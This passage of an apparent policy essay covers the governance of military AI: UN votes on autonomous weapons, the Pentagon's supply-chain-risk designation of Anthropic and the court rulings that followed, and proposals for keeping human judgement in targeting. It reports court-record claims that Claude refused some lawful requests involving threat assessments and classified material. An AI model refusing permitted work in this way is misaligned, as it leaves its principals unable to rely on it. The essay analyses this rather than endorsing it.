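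| Autumn 2025 | 156 | A UN resolution backing the expert group's work, without a call to start negotiations at once |
| August 2026 | More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations based on the group's text |
| Early September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | A UN committee resolution with a call to negotiate an instrument |

The smaller numbers are the better guide to what could happen within the CCW. Seventy of its 128 parties is about 55%, a clear majority but far from consensus. The rise from 42 to 76 in a year shows growing support, particularly since the rolling text was still unfinished at the March session Varella (2026) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

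The October vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The 163 states in favour were about 84% of its members. A vote there cannot oblige anyone to negotiate, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so a government could support the resolution without promising to accept binding limits. But the vote does make it harder to claim that only a few campaigners want rules.

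States disagree even about voluntary principles. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it. The declaration was not legally binding, so the right to reject binding rules cannot explain their refusal. They may have expected the voluntary principles to become binding obligations later, as Türkiye evidently did in Geneva, or they may have disliked the principles themselves.

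### Anthropic's two limits

The claim about suppliers arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

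In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The government then went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

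The Pentagon argued that commanders could not depend on software whose maker had restricted its use. According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The two sides had also disagreed over a sensitive military operation overseas. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that operations become uncertain when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

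Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also argued that the government had misused a security law to punish it for its public views, and had bypassed the normal process for cancelling federal contracts. The legal blog Notice & Comment similarly argues that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

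### Two courts and two laws

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Lin called the government's supporting record "slim". She found that officials had no basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

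On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk, and did not require malicious intent. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms and not for its opinions.

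Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that, in her reading of the law, a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose this kind of risk. She objected that Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what they will do.

The judges in both rulings had to decide what two procurement laws allow and how far to trust the government on security, not whether a supplier ought to limit autonomous weapons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation during the case, after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

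On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials supported the request. They warned that companies will avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

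On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision remains in effect in the meantime.

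### What a government can demand from a supplier

Sovereignty clearly supports a government's right to refuse a product that comes with conditions it dislikes. It gives much less support to banning the supplier's unrelated business with other companies, because that business takes no decisions away from the armed forces.

The Pentagon's worry about reliability also combines two problems, known limits on use and unexpected refusals. If a truck maker forbids an army to use its trucks against protesters, the army knows the limit in advance and can buy other trucks for that purpose. But if the trucks could also stop by themselves whenever their software detected a possible protest, a commander moving troops to the front would have good reason to worry. Claude's reported refusals resemble the second case. Anthropic's two contractual bans are closer to the first, though vague wording could make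 them a source of uncertainty too. For instance, a Patriot battery in automatic mode can kill a pilot, and the parties might disagree over whether that is "lethal autonomous warfare".

A stronger argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not a technology executive, and few people would want a company to decide which wars its customers may fight. But "any lawful use" leaves a great deal to the department, because its rules on human judgement in autonomous weapons come mainly from its own directive, which it can rewrite without a vote in Congress. If Congress set the limits by law, elected representatives would make the decision and no supplier would need to impose limits.

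Conditions on the use of weapons are also fairly common. The United States restricts what foreign governments may do with the arms it sells them, and those governments remain sovereign when they accept the restrictions. The seller here is a state that answers to its own voters, but the buyer still gives up some freedom in return for something it wants.

### Consent as a use of sovereignty

The main reply to all three claims, based on that exchange, is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to limits. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave this reply to Germany in 1923. Germany had refused to let a British ship, the *Wimbledon*, carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, although a treaty required it to keep the canal open. The court held that the right to enter into such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty.

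A treaty on autonomous weapons need not violate sovereignty. The states that want one are not asking for the power to impose it, and a state that signed could later withdraw, as five European countries have done with the landmine ban. Signing could also lead other states to restrain themselves, which a state cannot achieve by keeping its own freedom to act, although inspectors would struggle to verify that restraint. Similarly, the Pentagon lost no sovereignty by using Claude under a contract that contained two bans, and it was free to end that contract.

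But a state that has the right to consent to a treaty can also refuse it, so the reply gives no state a reason to sign. Russia can accept everything the court said in 1923 and still judge that a treaty would do it more harm than good. Consent can also be less free than it looks. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, which opened the Kiel Canal, after losing the First World War. A small state that depends on a powerful ally for weapons may have little choice about the ally's terms, and a company facing a three-day deadline from its largest potential customer may not have much more.

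The reply also concerns only the state that owns the weapons. A country that expects to be attacked with them has an equal claim to sovereignty and may want a ban for that reason. Under the consensus rule, either state can block a decision, but blocking helps only the one that is content with no new rules.

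## What would keep human judgement central in practice?

A government that rejects a treaty can still limit how its own forces use AI, as the United States has done since 2012. Official standards tend to be loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the UK asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states want "meaningful human control". An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could claim to meet any of these standards. The proposals differ more in what they would require people to do and which failures that would prevent.

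### Limits set before launch

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others within limits:

- **Target:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- **Place, duration and scale:** tight enough for the user to judge a specific attack.
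- **Situation:** for example, only where no civilians are present.
- **Supervision:** a person able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

These limits address the problem that the user's judgement goes out of date while the weapon searches. An officer can find out what will be in four square kilometres of farmland over the next 20 minutes, but not what will pass through 400 square kilometres over ten hours.

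The ban on targeting people would remove the hardest recognition tasks, such as telling whether a soldier is surrendering. It would have ruled out the "Terminator mode" attack reported near Chasiv Yar. But a drone could still destroy a tank with its crew inside, so the ban only partly answers the dignity objection. The limits also apply only to weapons, so they would not have affected Lavender or the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

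### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because different weapons and situations need different amounts of judgement.

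Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. These rules should help prevent attacks outside the intended area and the use of badly tested weapons.

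Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Arms Control Association pointed out that clearer review steps also show developers how to get a weapon approved. Both criticisms are fair, since the directive makes officials take responsibility for a weapon but prohibits no type of autonomous weapon outright.

The directive also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which appears to leave out software like Maven that only recommends targets. CSIS proposes closing this gap by updating the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole kill chain.

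### Was the directive changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. By law, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that competitors disregard it. A weapon could be controllable in this sense even if nobody had judged any of its individual attacks.

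Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes stricter rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. They would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that requires, including supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. However, the testing office that would check these systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

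The House passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill in mid-November, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported, so the Senate committee's rules were not yet law.

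### Halting AI target recommendations

Two campaigning organisations want to stop the use of AI for choosing targets until better rules exist. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls for a halt to systems that "generate, identify or recommend targets". Article 36 also wants people to have the right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Residents of a war zone could hardly enforce that right against a hostile army, but the right might restrain the companies that hold their data.

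Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to keep the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle, and make systems predictable, explainable and traceable. States removed those last three qualities from the UN text in September.

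A halt to AI targeting would mainly prevent the mass production of targets, as in Gaza. Defenders reply that it would also give up the technology's benefits for civilians. Article 36 answers that "imagined benefits" should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars. The evidence that AI caused that harm is weaker than Article 36 implies. But only armed forces can collect the data for a fair test, so it is reasonable to expect them to produce the proof.

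A halt also need not cover software that only removes targets from a target list. According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope for software that automatically checks targets against public sources such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person for review. Such a check might have flagged the Minab school. Article 36's wording seems to permit these checks, but Human Rights Watch's phrase "any AI system" makes it less clear whether they would be allowed.

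A traceable record of each AI recommendation would have let US Central Command say what part AI played in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. To address Davidovic's concern about evidence that an AI agent leaves out, the record would also have to list what the agent searched and discarded.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that "meaningful human control" assumes too much micromanagement. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, method and desired result of an operation, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They would delegate authority to machines in the same way. For example, a commander might order machines to stop drone launches from a valley by Friday without crossing the river or striking any building that civilians use.

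An earlier version by Devitt borrowed from medicine. Just as patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept, a commander could specify in advance what a machine may do in various situations.

Hepworth and colleagues include a table rating how well the principles of mission command apply to machines, and it shows the model's weakness. According to the table, mutual trust does not apply, and shared understanding, commander's intent and initiative apply only in some contexts. A commander gives a captain freedom partly because the captain understands the order's purpose. There is less justification for giving the same freedom to a machine that only sometimes understands that purpose.

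Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so somebody is always responsible. That chain identifies who sent the machine, but the people in it may not have considered whether a particular attack was justified.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should require the armed forces to suspend the AI system from comparable missions. The idea comes from the software industry's "error budget", under which engineers stop releasing new versions once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. Under Hudson's proposal, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain the system's role.

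The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while it was still investigating the Minab strike. US forces struck about 7,000 of their 13,000 targets after 12 March. A pause after the strike would not have saved the school, but auditors could have used it to look for other targets with equally old records before staff approved more of them.

The rule would need careful drafting, because an enemy could invent casualties to switch off a useful system that troops might depend on for protection. Limiting the rule to "comparable missions" helps, because the armed forces could suspend AI-assisted strikes on buildings without affecting air defence. Someone outside the Pentagon would also have to decide whether evidence is credible, given the Pentagon's delay in publishing the Minab report.

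Hudson notes a related ICRC recommendation to re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would extend Pentagon AI policy to software that influences the choice of targets, but would not require a pause.

### One strike, step by step

A hypothetical strike shows where these proposals would have a human decide. Software detects three vans from a drone launch site repeatedly stopping at a furniture warehouse in a nearby town. It correctly identifies the warehouse as a drone workshop and recommends it as a target. But the army's record of the building is four years old, and a charity has since opened a food bank in the annex, where about 60 people queue between 9 a.m. and noon.

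The times below are assumptions for a careful review of a building that is not about to move.

| Step | What a person decides | What that person must know | Staff time | Most relevant proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Whether to pursue the recommendation | Why the software chose the building, and how often such choices are wrong | 5 minutes | Traceability; under a halt, analysts would have to find the building themselves |
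| Fix | Whether the record is still correct | Its age, recent images and public information | 45 minutes | Informed human decisions |
| Track | Whether staff have watched for long enough | Who comes and goes at each hour | 15 minutes, spread over a day | Limits on speed |
| Target | Whether, when and how to attack | The workshop's military value, the likely deaths at each hour, and the alternatives | 30 minutes each for a commander and a lawyer | Limits on speed and scale |
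| Engage | Whether anything has changed | The current scene, and how to abort | 5 minutes | Directive 3000.09; the Senate text |
| Assess | What the strike did, and whether to pause | Casualty reports and the software's role | 30 minutes | The stop rule; the Senate's incident log |

The check at the second step finds the food bank's website. A day of observation shows that the annex is empty at night, so the commander attacks at 2 a.m. An officer with 20 seconds to decide might have approved the same recommendation for 10 a.m., when people would be queuing outside. The software was right about the workshop, but human judgement about when to attack saves lives.

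Of the other two models, the ICRC's suggested limits would rule out sending an autonomous drone to hunt the vans, because vans are not military by nature and the town is full of civilians. Under meaningful human command, the commander might spend an hour writing an order for the whole operation. If the machines then attacked 40 targets, the commander's judgement would average 90 seconds per target, all of it before anyone knew about the food bank.

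The full review takes 160 minutes of staff time per target. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would therefore take about 220 people on 12-hour shifts, roughly a tenth of the targeting staff for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A large military could provide that many people. But they would have to include 42 commanders and 42 lawyers, who would be harder to find because few people have the necessary authority or training.

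### Delay

Commanders object that some targets must be struck quickly. A workshop will still be there tomorrow, but a rocket launcher may fire and drive away within ten minutes. Armed forces are also working to make decisions faster. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, the British army tested ASGARD, a prototype network meant to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

Human Rights Watch gives the best answer to this objection. It accepts that the precautions an army can feasibly take depend on the circumstances, but argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. A short check can therefore be justified when a launcher is about to fire, but not when an officer has four minutes for a warehouse because headquarters wants 1,000 targets by tomorrow.

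Attackers can argue that surprise sometimes requires speed, since destroying air defences in the first hour protects their pilots. That justifies hurrying those strikes, but not striking every other building on the target list on the first day.

In a memo of 28 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of those weapons but leaves the rules on their use unchanged. Weighing the risk of delay makes sense for weapons that shoot down drones, but it would be more dangerous for strikes on buildings, where a hurried mistake can kill dozens of civilians.

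### Lost communications

Jamming can make continuous supervision impossible, which is a central reason Hepworth and colleagues prefer command over control. Under their model, the machine can keep working within its orders when the communications link fails.

The ICRC's limits on target, area and duration work even without a link to the operator, because the user sets them before launch, but its requirement for timely intervention needs a link. An army that accepted that requirement would have to use fibre-optic cables or give up some attacks in heavily jammed areas. Directive 3000.09 is more permissive, letting a weapon continue without a link as long as it stays within its commander's intentions. If it can no longer do so and cannot reach its operator, it has to stop.

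### Missile salvos

Existing proposals mostly allow for defence against large missile attacks. The directive exempts certain defensive systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. These systems can protect bases, ships and vehicles from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not affect them. Human Rights Watch's moratorium has no stated exception for them and would need one.

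The exemption is risky because a system designed to attack only objects can still kill people by mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Exempt systems still need testing, but they do not go through a senior review, where someone might question criteria as broad as Patriot's.

### An enemy who ignores the limits

The unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that it also tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight.

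An army's existing duty to spare civilians still applies when its enemy commits violations, so those violations do not excuse skipping feasible checks. This argument does not cover new limits that go beyond the law, and none of the proposals fully explains why a state should accept such limits on its own.

Some measures would weaken a country that adopted them alone far more than others. Keeping records, checking the age of a target's file and auditing disasters take staff time but barely reduce fighting power, and they also help an army avoid wasting missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would weaken an army more where jamming is heavy. A complete halt to AI recommendations would weaken it the most, particularly if it were defending against an invader that uses AI to find its artillery. A country in that position would probably agree to a halt only if its enemy did too.
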